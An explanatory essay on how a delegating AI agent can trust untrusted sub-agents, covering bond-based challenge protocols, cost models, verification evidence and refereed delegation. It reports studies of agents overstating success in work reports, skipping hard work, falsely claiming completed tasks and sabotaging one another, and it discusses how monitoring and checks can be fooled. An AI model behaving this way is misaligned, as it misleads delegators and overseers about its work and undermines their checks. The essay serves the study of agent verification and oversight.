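# Delegating work to untrusted AI sub-agents: how errors are caught and when correct work can be expected

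## The problem and the proposed mechanism

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a code editor, a browser or a digital wallet. Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. The agent that hands over a task and relies on the result is the delegator, and the agent that does the task is the sub-agent. Often the delegator doesn't know its sub-agents, can't tell them exactly what it wants and can't confirm what they send back, so it needs some other reason to believe that the work is right.

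One candidate is to have the sub-agent put down a deposit. Anyone who exposes a mistake in its work can win part of the deposit, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements about what counts as a mistake. *Horus* (Shi and Joo, 2025) gives a short design of this kind and boldly claims that correct work emerges by itself in any system where "exposing error is cheaper than committing it". The protocol has two names, Horus from the paper's title and Operator from Shi and Joo's company, Operator Labs.

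### Why an agent delegates

Some tasks are too big for one agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. A lead agent was responsible for dividing the problem among 999 helpers, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. Splitting a task also lets a delegator draw on skills it lacks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that a narrow sub-task is easier to match with a capable worker than a broad request.

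Trust was hardly an issue in the Fermat run. Every helper ran the same model in a sealed environment with no internet access, and one company monitored them all. Every proof also had to pass a check in Lean, a programming language in which the computer verifies each step, so a helper had little chance of passing off a bad proof as a good one.

In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched an open market where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). An agent posts a job, finds a worker and pays only on delivery. For complex jobs, a contract holds the money in escrow until the terms are met (The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid*, 2026). Payment on delivery protects a buyer from a worker that disappears, but on its own it doesn't protect against a worker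 that delivers something that only looks finished.

*Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a paper about credentials for agents, cites one marketplace's report of 69,000 bots making 165 million transactions, worth $50 million in total, with no shared trust system. The average transaction was worth about 30 cents, which leaves almost nothing to spend on inspecting each one. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme, run by the British government research agency, to build tools that let agents deal securely with one another in environments they cannot trust.

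### What low trust means

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a worker can carry out a task in line with its explicit constraints and implicit intent. Trust is low when the delegator has little basis for this belief.

An agent with a job to do can do it alone, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, return to one that has earned its trust, or use one it knows nothing about. A public record of past work helps in the last case, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a worker can inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs, and a newcomer has no record. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

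The same study measured how well models notice a liar. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models (Anthropic's mid-sized line) fell to 0.62 on the routing task, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Greater ability therefore helps, at least when several sources describe the same thing, but a delegator with a single sub-agent has no second report to compare.

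Effort is also hidden. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully see. The agent may cut corners once it has the job (hidden action, or moral hazard), or it may have concealed beforehand that it was unable to do the job (hidden information, or adverse selection). The gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets is the agency loss. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this framework to a supervising AI agent and its sub-agents, and illustrates the standard remedy with a gold mine. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger sum from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks because extra effort earns him nothing, so the employer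 pays as little as possible and expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

The bonus works because the employer can see the gold. A delegator often cannot tell whether the delivered work is good, so someone has to assess it before the delegator can pay for results.

Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although a system may exploit loopholes in the measure of success it was trained on. They expect this to change in markets where agents act for different owners with unknown objectives. Rauba and colleagues treat scheming as rational for an agent that has conflicting goals and private information and is imperfectly monitored. Delegation is a concern even without scheming, because an owner who pays for a sub-agent's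 computing has a reason to have it do less.

Even if the sub-agent does its honest best, the delegator may not have asked for what it wanted. A contract is incomplete when it leaves open what the parties should do in some situation that may arise, and under enough uncertainty every contract is incomplete. Shi and Joo take the formal theory from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, and its extension to AI from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who argued that alignment, like human contracting, depends on the ability to interpret and respond to unwritten norms. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which leaves out size, budget and date. One of its experiments shows how such gaps can lead to conflict. Three copies of a model were each told to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. With every model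 tested, the copies soon took one another for saboteurs and began sabotaging one another in return, though 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

To observe its sub-agents fully, Rauba and colleagues explain, a supervising agent would have to absorb every document they retrieved, every tool call and every step of reasoning. But a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and tends to lose information in long texts. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Human overseers face the same problems and have less time, and there is little point in delegating work that takes longer to review than to do. Meanwhile, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents are beginning to trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Supervisors can still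 use quick tests and spot checks, but they can't inspect everything.

### A data migration for $50

Suppose a lead agent pays a sub-agent $50 to migrate customer records from an old format to a new one. Most records convert easily, but some are hard, perhaps because a date makes no sense or two customers share a number. The sub-agent saves $30 by skipping the hard ones. A full check costs $5, and an unnoticed error costs the lead agent $400.

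If nobody checks, the sub-agent gains $30 by skipping and the lead agent loses $400. Withholding the $50 fee would recover only an eighth of that loss, and only if the lead agent noticed the fault in time. A check costs $5, a tenth of the fee. The outcome depends on who has a reason to pay for the check and whether the sub-agent expects anyone to do so.

### The Operator protocol, step by step

Shi and Joo want to give strangers that reason. They have a commercial stake in the subject. The *Operator.io* entry in the directory of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists both men as founders of the company, which offers a service for deploying and directing fleets of agents.

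The delegator first publishes a task in three parts: data, intent and constraints. The data are the raw input, here the old data set. The intent is the objective, here a complete and faithful copy in the new format. The constraints set which methods are allowed for doing and verifying the work, and how long other parties have to object. Agents that want the job reply with a proposed strategy and a bond, which is money that a party deposits and loses if it turns out to be wrong. The delegator selects one agent, and the network then locks the bond. The network is a blockchain or a similar shared record that no party can alter without leaving traces.

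The chosen sub-agent, which the paper calls the "solver", does the work and publishes a result, made up of an output and its supporting evidence. For the migration, the output is the new data set, and the evidence might be a log that accounts for every record. Publication opens the challenge window, the period in which anyone can dispute the result. A checker is anyone who examines the result for errors, with no obligation to dispute it. To become a challenger, a checker must post the required bond and present its case, such as a list of records in the old data set that are missing from the new one. If the window closes without a valid challenge, the result becomes final and the sub-agent gets its bond back.

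A challenge creates a dispute, which contains the original task, the result and the challenger's argument. The network selects a judge or a panel of judges ("verifiers" in the paper) to decide it. Each judge first submits a sealed vote that it cannot change and opens it later, so that no judge can copy another (this is called "commit and reveal"). The judges rule for either the sub-agent or the challenger. The losing party forfeits all or part of its bond ("slashing"), and a challenger who wins collects a reward.

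The ruling has its own challenge window, during which a new challenger can dispute it before a new judge, whose ruling can be disputed in the same way. Judges post bonds, which they can lose if a later judge rules against them. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full window, though appeals of this kind may work differently in practice.

A result becomes final when no objections remain, without anyone comparing it with a known correct answer. Shi and Joo connect this with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge depends on exposing claims to refutation. They also draw on Friedrich Hayek's account of prices as a way of pooling scattered information, on mechanism design (the economics of designing rules that lead self-interested parties to behave as the designer wishes), and on the blockchain systems Bitcoin, Ethereum and UMA. UMA settles disputed claims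 by economic consensus, but only claims with a limited set of possible answers. The Operator protocol is meant to do the same for tasks in general.

### The falsification condition

Whether "final" also means "correct" depends on whether somebody would have objected to an incorrect result. Shi and Joo express the requirement in an inequality that they call the falsification condition:

B > F / P_e

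B is the bond at risk. F is the cost of a challenge, and P_e is the estimated probability that an error exists. (Elsewhere in the paper the same symbol stands for the probability that a wrong result draws a challenge, which is a different quantity.)

The inequality shows when checking the migration is profitable on average. A checker spends F and wins the bond B if there is an error, which has probability P_e. The expected gain is therefore P_e × B − F, which is positive exactly when B is larger than F / P_e. If a check costs $5 and there is a one-in-ten chance that the sub-agent skipped records, the bond has to exceed $50. With a $60 bond, the checker makes an average of $1 per job. If the chance of an error is one in a hundred, the bond has to exceed $500, which is ten times what the job pays.

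Requiring a deposit from the challenger raises the bond the sub-agent must post. If the challenger forfeits its deposit, B_C, whenever the challenge fails, its expected cost grows by (1 − P_e) × B_C. In the one-in-ten case, a $20 deposit adds $18 to the $5, so the sub-agent's bond must exceed $230 before a challenge pays. This calculation assumes the challenger bets before knowing whether there is an error. A challenger that has already found the missing records runs a much smaller risk of losing its deposit.

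The same condition applies to judges, whose bonds must exceed the cost of challenging a ruling, divided by the probability that the ruling is wrong and somebody can show it. For a chain of appeals, Shi and Joo add up the expected gain from a challenge at each round, giving later rounds less weight, and require the total to stay positive.

The paper concludes from this that correct work is the system's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. On this account, if sub-agents work honestly, every demonstrable error is challenged and judges rule correctly, then a sub-agent that starts skipping records invites a challenge and risks losing its bond. A checker that lets an error go gives up a profit, and a judge that rules wrongly exposes its own deposit to the next challenger. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that honesty is strictly dominant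 for the sub-agent, which would mean that it pays better whatever the others do.

The inequality omits the $30 that the sub-agent saves by skipping, and this omission affects the size of the bond. Also, if nobody ever cheats, checkers find nothing and have little reason to keep checking, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

### What the argument assumes

Shi and Joo assume that all participants maximise expected value, meaning that they weigh each possible gain and loss by its probability and choose the option with the best total. They also assume that if a result is incorrect, at least one participant can detect the error and demonstrate it at finite cost, and that the falsification condition holds for every role.

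The argument depends heavily on its premise about detection. The premise is easy to meet for the migration, since anyone with access to both data sets can compare them. For business advice, it is hard to say what would count as demonstrating an error. The paper acknowledges this in its remarks on deployment, where it limits the protocol to "tractably falsifiable tasks". Its conclusion nevertheless promises a system for "arbitrary tasks", although the argument supports only the restricted version.

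According to those remarks, judges should also be independent enough that they do not all overlook the same error, and each deployment should publish standards for reading ambiguous tasks, including whether the letter or the spirit of an instruction takes precedence when they conflict. Where an error seems so unlikely that nobody would look for it, the operator can pay challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit. Shi and Joo expect the protocol to cover more cases as language models improve, because errors will become easier to demonstrate and more likely to be found.

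The paper supports that forecast and its other claims by reasoning, without data, experiments or simulations. Its applications, which include evaluating AI models, reviewing open-source code and selling private shares, are sketches of how the protocol could work.

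## Deciding what to hand over and how to state it

A delegator can always do the job itself, without bonds or judges. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models when delegating is the better choice. The model describes a human employee who can pass tasks to an AI system, but the same calculation applies to a lead agent and its sub-agent.

### When delegating pays

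The worker in the model chooses d, the probability of delegating, and s, the effort spent on checking what comes back. Both lie between 0 and 1. The worker gets the task right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Checking exposes an AI error with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task by hand. The chance of a good result is

p = (1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

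and the expected cost is

cost = (1 − d) C_w + d [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) φ(s) C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of using the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The worker gains b from a success, loses ℓ from a failure and pays the cost either way.

For any given amount of checking, both formulas are straight lines in d, so the worker's payoff is too. Unless that line is flat, the payoff is highest at one end, so the worker delegates always or never. This leaves three sensible options: work by hand, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. A small change in ability or cost can tilt the line from slightly downhill to slightly uphill, and the best choice then jumps from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The jump depends on the payoff being a straight line. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of d, a range appears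 in between where partial delegation is best.

In their worked example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, and is right 75% of the time, while the AI is right 65% of the time. Unchecked delegation lowers the success rate by ten points, an expected loss to the worker of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. A worker who is bad at checking therefore delegates everything if manual work takes 1.41 in effort and nothing if it takes 1.39. If a better AI is right 70% of the time, the break-even point falls to 0.7, so a worker whose manual work takes 1 in effort switches to unchecked delegation, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The better AI makes the work worse, even though the worker chose rationally. The employer has more at stake in the result than the worker and gets only part of the benefit of the saved labour.

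Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, where success meant agreeing with experts on all 14 possible findings. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but succeeded in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% alone. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The example shows how to estimate the model's parameters but doesn't test the theory.

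Suppose the lead agent could do the data migration itself for $80 without mistakes, and a sub-agent's work is faulty with probability q. Suppose also that the $5 check finds any fault, and that if it finds one, the lead agent redoes the job and doesn't get its $50 back.

| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without checking | $50 + $400q | q is below 1.6% |
| Delegate and check | $55 + $80q | q is between 1.6% and 31% |
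| Do the job itself | $80 | q is above 31% |

If the check cost more than $24, checked delegation would never be the cheapest option. The lead agent would trust the sub-agent without checking when q was below 7.5% and not hire it when q was higher. A cheaper check makes it worthwhile to hire a moderately unreliable sub-agent.

The table uses a fixed q, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. But if the sub-agent skips the hard records whenever nobody will check them, q is 1 and unchecked delegation costs $450.

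Current agents probably don't weigh these drawbacks. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 used an average of 4.9 sub-agents per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B used between 0.2 and 0.4. Readiness to delegate looked more like a trait of the model than something that raised its score.

### Which tasks suit delegation

Tomašev and colleagues also count the overhead of negotiating, drafting the contract and choosing whom to hire. For a short, predictable task with little at stake, this overhead can exceed the value of the task, so the delegator should do the task itself. For other tasks, they list eleven properties to consider, including complexity, duration and how much private context the worker needs. Verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity matter most for a system that relies on disputes.

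Verifiability is how easily and cheaply a result can be confirmed (the price of the check in the table above). A delegator can accept a mathematical proof from a stranger if a program can confirm it, but open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. You can rewrite a bad draft of an email, but you can't recall the email after sending it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, after a failure, the system reassign a reversible task automatically, but stop the work or call in a human if the task is critical and irreversible. Reversibility also determines whether a challenge window is useful. If the lead agent deletes the old customer records on the day the new ones arrive, someone who successfully challenges the work a week later receives some money, but the old records are still lost.

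A task's subjectivity is how much its success depends on taste. Nobody can prove that a logo isn't compelling, so designing one needs rounds of feedback from the person who wanted it. A contract with a yes-or-no outcome suits tasks whose success can be judged on facts.

Their rule for difficult tasks is "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a piece of work only if someone can check its outcome precisely. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting it until every piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test.

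I expect that some tasks can't be split entirely into parts that can be checked. A business plan, for example, contains market figures, which a checker can look up, and a recommendation, which remains a matter of judgement however finely you divide it.

A result can also fail as a whole even though each piece passes its own check. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on one platform where agents build software. Some applications passed every separate check but had no visual styling, or had menus that linked to pages no agent had created. The platform found these faults only when it started the complete application and used it as a visitor would. A delegator that splits a task therefore needs a condition for the assembled result as well as for each piece.

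### Stating the migration as conditions

The instruction "Migrate the data" is too vague for a challenger to point to a specific failure. The lead agent can replace it with conditions that a single counterexample would refute.

| Condition | What shows a breach |
|---|---|
| Every row of the old data set has exactly one counterpart, either in the new data set or on a list of exceptions. | A row with no counterpart, or with two |
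| Every field holds the old value, converted by the published rules. | An old record beside its incorrect new version |
| Two customers who share a number remain two customers, and the later one gets a new number. | Two old records and the single new record that replaced them |
| If a joining date makes no sense, the sub-agent uses the date of the customer's first invoice. | An invoice whose date differs from the one in the new record |
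| The exceptions list contains only records that no rule covers. | A listed record that a rule would have converted |
| The old data set stays as it was. | A difference between the old data set and the lead agent's backup |
| The billing program gives the same total for every migrated customer with either data set. | A customer whose totals differ |

Without the condition on exceptions, the sub-agent could list every hard record as an exception and keep the lead agent's $30 without breaking any rule. The billing condition covers the assembled result, and the backup makes the job reversible.

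To write such rules, the lead agent has to know which kinds of records are hard to handle. It can find out by first delegating a small, separate task of listing every record that breaks the old format's rules. Some gaps will remain, and any undefined word could lead to a dispute. Open checking also lets strangers see the records, so the lead agent would have to replace names and addresses with codes before publishing them.

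### Why the sub-agent's own report is not evidence

The sub-agent will probably return the new data set with a message saying that all records have moved and all tests pass. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. The message doesn't meet that standard, because the agent that did the work wrote it.

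Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often such messages are wrong. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and took one work report from each session that had one, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

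Yang and colleagues sorted by type of error a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. The set overrepresents errors that users notice, so the true mix of errors may differ.

In one of the cases, a database migration required the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but for some tables its code stopped before making sure that the indexes existed. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place. The tests in both cases were real, so a checker who only confirmed that they had passed would have accepted the work.

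A checker who has the record can do much better. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the record and looks for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's macro-F1 score was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. Macro-F1 balances missed errors against false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally.

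Older models were poor judges of whether a task had succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could judge customer-service conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, whatever instructions they were given, because they took a confident closing message as a sign of success. Advani also checked agents' claims against the database. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, although the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

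Better models haven't removed the problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that misalignment between agents and developers became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that reports in SWE-chat mentioned about one action in eleven, and that a model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The further an agent had strayed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan, so a delegator may be reading about the work the agent intended to do.

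Lead agents can be too ready to believe what sub-agents report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false statement from a fellow agent but accepted the same statement when it arrived as a sub-agent's result.

### Rare errors that do a lot of damage

Work can also deteriorate without anyone cheating. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, using exactly reversible edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without an answer key. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits.

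The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. A short trial would have revealed little of this loss, since the best three still scored between 94% and 97% after one round trip. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98%. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations, which is a problem for a delegator that plans to split a data set among several sub-agents and join the results.

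About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs, which is roughly one failure per twenty round trips if failures are spread evenly over the ten in a run. The more reliable the worker, the more it costs to find each remaining error. If migrations failed at this rate and each check cost $5, a checker would spend about $100 for every failure it found, so the falsification condition would require a bond of more than twice the fee.

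The right check depends on the type of damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it. Counting the rows in the new data set would catch a deletion but miss an altered invoice amount, so the lead agent has to compare individual fields.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little human intervention and only simple tools. Commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised software. The tested models are also no longer the newest, and scores had been rising fast. GPT 4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much content a current agent would lose, but the models' uneven failures are still a reason not to judge a sub-agent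 by a few good results.

### Completion and correctness

Software that coordinates agents needs a rule for deciding when a job is finished. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the procedure and reached the end, from a verification contract, which establishes that the output is right. In the paper's example, a job counts as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed this at least twice. An agent could meet these requirements without running any tests. A later program might then accept any message containing "tests: pass" and treat the agent's claim as an official result.

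Two common standards for connecting agents are the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai note that both help systems work together, but neither establishes that delegation is trustworthy.

A false completion mark can do more harm than an error message, because the next agent acts on it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports experiments that corrupted an agent's list of finished steps. In all twelve runs where the only fault was a step wrongly marked as done, the agent skipped that step and the task failed.

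Automated tests are better evidence than a completion mark, but they only cover the cases their author thought of. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that a passing test run doesn't show that the tests were sufficient or that the change matches what the delegator intended. The problem is worse if the sub-agent writes the tests, as it did on the platform Shaikh and colleagues studied. The lead agent should supply the tests itself, or at least specify the conditions they have to cover.

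The lead agent's checks need to be tested too. Shaikh and colleagues reintroduced known faults to see whether their automated safeguards reacted, and deleted two that no fault could trigger, because "a guard that cannot fail is not evidence". The lead agent can do the same by removing ten records from a copy of the new data set and running the check on it. It should also run the check on a small migration that it knows is correct. Faulty checks on the platform blocked correct work in twelve incidents, and in the worst one an agent used 107 turns without getting any change accepted. If a check like that decided who loses a bond, an honest sub-agent would lose its bond because of the lead agent's mistake.

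### What to deliver with the output

A checker needs material it can compare with the conditions. For the migration, the most useful material is a diff, which lists every difference between the old and new versions. It should show each old field beside its new value and name the rule that explains the change. The checker can challenge any difference that has no rule.

Test results should include the full output, the command that produced it and the exact version of the data. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, which showed only that the checker had examined 236 files. They recommend stating, with each claim of success, the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked.

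The sub-agent should also save intermediate states, such as a copy of the data after each batch of 500 records. A few bad steps can cause most of the damage, and with these copies a checker can find the batch that went wrong and the lead agent can redo only that part.

A log of every action helps explain errors and recover from them. In the experiments with false completion marks, an append-only log, in which the system can add entries but never change old ones, was enough to restore the right decision at 409 of the 417 points where the false marks had changed it. The lead agent has to ask for the log before work starts. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tested how much of a decision investigators could reconstruct from the records of simulated cases. They could reconstruct 100% for ordinary software without agents, but 53.6% when several agents worked across different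 software systems.

A log's reliability also depends on who writes it. In SWE-chat, the software running the agent recorded each action, so the agent did not write the log itself. A stranger's sub-agent runs on its owner's computer, and the owner can edit the log or invent one. A digital signature would prove who sent the log, but not that it is true. The lead agent can require that the work run on a system controlled by a neutral party, or rely on evidence that a checker can reproduce. For example, anyone who has both data sets can recompute the diff without relying on the sub-agent's account.

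## Choosing how the result will be checked

A full check of the data migration costs $5. For other jobs, a check can cost almost nothing or more than the work itself, depending on the method. The lead agent has to choose the method before delegating, because most methods require the sub-agent to save or produce something while it works.

### Doing the work again

The most obvious check is to repeat the job and compare the results. This needs little preparation, but it costs as much as the job. A lead agent that migrates the records again itself, at a cost of $80, saves nothing by hiring a sub-agent. It could instead pay a second sub-agent $50 and accept the new data set if both versions match, but the total would then be $100, still more than doing the job itself. Duplicating work makes sense only if the delegator can't do the job itself or would pay far more to do so.

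Matching results are also weaker evidence than they seem. If both sub-agents drop the hard records, their data sets will still match. A mismatch proves that a sub-agent made a mistake only if the task has exactly one correct output. Two good translations of the same letter, for example, will differ. The lead agent's conversion rules avoid this problem for the migration because they specify what each new record should contain.

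With three or more workers, the delegator can accept the majority's answer, which is correct as long as most workers are honest. Another method needs only one honest worker.

### Refereed delegation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a weak computer that hands a computation to several powerful servers it doesn't trust. If two servers run the same program on the same data and get different results, there must be a step where their computations first differ. A referee that finds this step can redo it to see which server got it wrong, without repeating the rest of the computation.

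Suppose a program converts the customer records in 1,024 batches, one batch per step. After each step, its state consists of the records converted so far and any other data it needs for later steps, such as the last customer number it assigned. Two sub-agents, A and B, run the program. In batch 700, two customers share a number. A gives the later one a new number, as the rules require, but B has removed that part of the program to save effort. Their states match through step 699 and differ from step 700 onwards.

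Sending the referee 1,024 copies of a growing data set would be slow, so the sub-agents send hashes, which are short strings computed from the data. With a collision-resistant hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A sub-agent that sends the hash of a state is therefore committed to that state, because it can't later produce a different one with the same hash.

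The sub-agents agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one. The referee asks each of them for the hash of the state halfway between, then keeps the half where they agree on the first state and disagree on the last.

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | The dispute now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 512 and 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 512 and 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 640 and 768 |
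| 4 | 704 | Different | 640 and 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 672 and 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 688 and 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 696 and 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 696 and 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 698 and 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 699 and 700 |

The referee now gets the state after step 699 from either sub-agent, checks that it matches the agreed hash, and runs step 700 itself. The result matches A's hash, so B loses. The referee has converted only one of the 1,024 batches. Doubling the length of the job adds only one round, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

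If two runs could diverge, agree again and then diverge again, the search might not find the first difference. That doesn't matter, because if the two sides agree before a step and disagree after it, at least one of them must be wrong about that step.

The referee doesn't need the whole state either. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Merkle tree lets a worker reveal a small part of the data it has committed to. The worker splits the data into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that a block belongs to a set of 1,024, the worker sends the block and ten hashes, which are enough to recompute the final hash. The referee can therefore ask for just the blocks that step 700 uses.

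Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. Their longer paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that uses only one round of messages but works for a narrower class of computations.

### One honest worker

The referee is guaranteed to get the correct result if at least one worker is honest, even if all the others lie. An honest worker wins every dispute because the referee calculates the disputed step itself and gets the same answer as the honest worker. With more than two workers, the referee can settle disputes one pair at a time until only one result is left.

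If every worker is dishonest, the procedure still eliminates all but one of the competing results, and the referee accepts the last one even though it is wrong. If all the workers report the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee never redoes a step. This is a danger in the migration because the easiest shortcut is the same for every worker.

Kong and colleagues try to make honesty worthwhile through payments instead of assuming that a worker is honest. Two workers each receive a modest fee if their results match. If the results differ, the referee investigates, pays the winner much more and pays the loser nothing. Suppose the workers are two sub-agents, the fee is $50 and the winner's reward is $100. If both agree to skip the hard records, each receives $50 and saves $30. A sub-agent that secretly does the full job loses the $30 saving but receives $100, so it ends up $20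 better off. Each therefore has a reason to betray the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kong and colleagues prove that honest work is the only equilibrium of their mechanism. If both sub-agents behave as predicted, the referee only has to compare two answers.

The proof assumes that the workers can talk to each other but cannot make binding promises about sharing the money. I doubt a delegator could prevent such promises in an open market of agents. One owner could run both workers under different names, and two strangers could use an automatic contract to split the reward. Two workers can also fail together without any agreement, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

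### Verde and the problem of rounding

The conversion program in the example follows fixed rules, but a sub-agent built on a language model also makes decisions by running the model. A referee can settle disputes about those decisions only if repeating the model's calculations gives the same result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks.

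Hashing the many gigabytes of state in a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) takes about 15 seconds, so hashing after every training step would be slow. In Verde's first phase, the workers instead save a limited number of checkpoints and send the referee all the hashes at once, which is faster in practice than halving when there are fewer than 100 hashes. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and the workers rerun the training steps just before it, saving checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step.

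With 20 checkpoints at each level, a worker reruns less than 6% of the training. With 100, it reruns less than 1.1%, but the storage needed for the eight-billion-parameter model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The second phase narrows the dispute to one operation within the training step, such as multiplying two matrices. If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or an earlier operation that both accept. The referee has to calculate only if they disagree about the operation's output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

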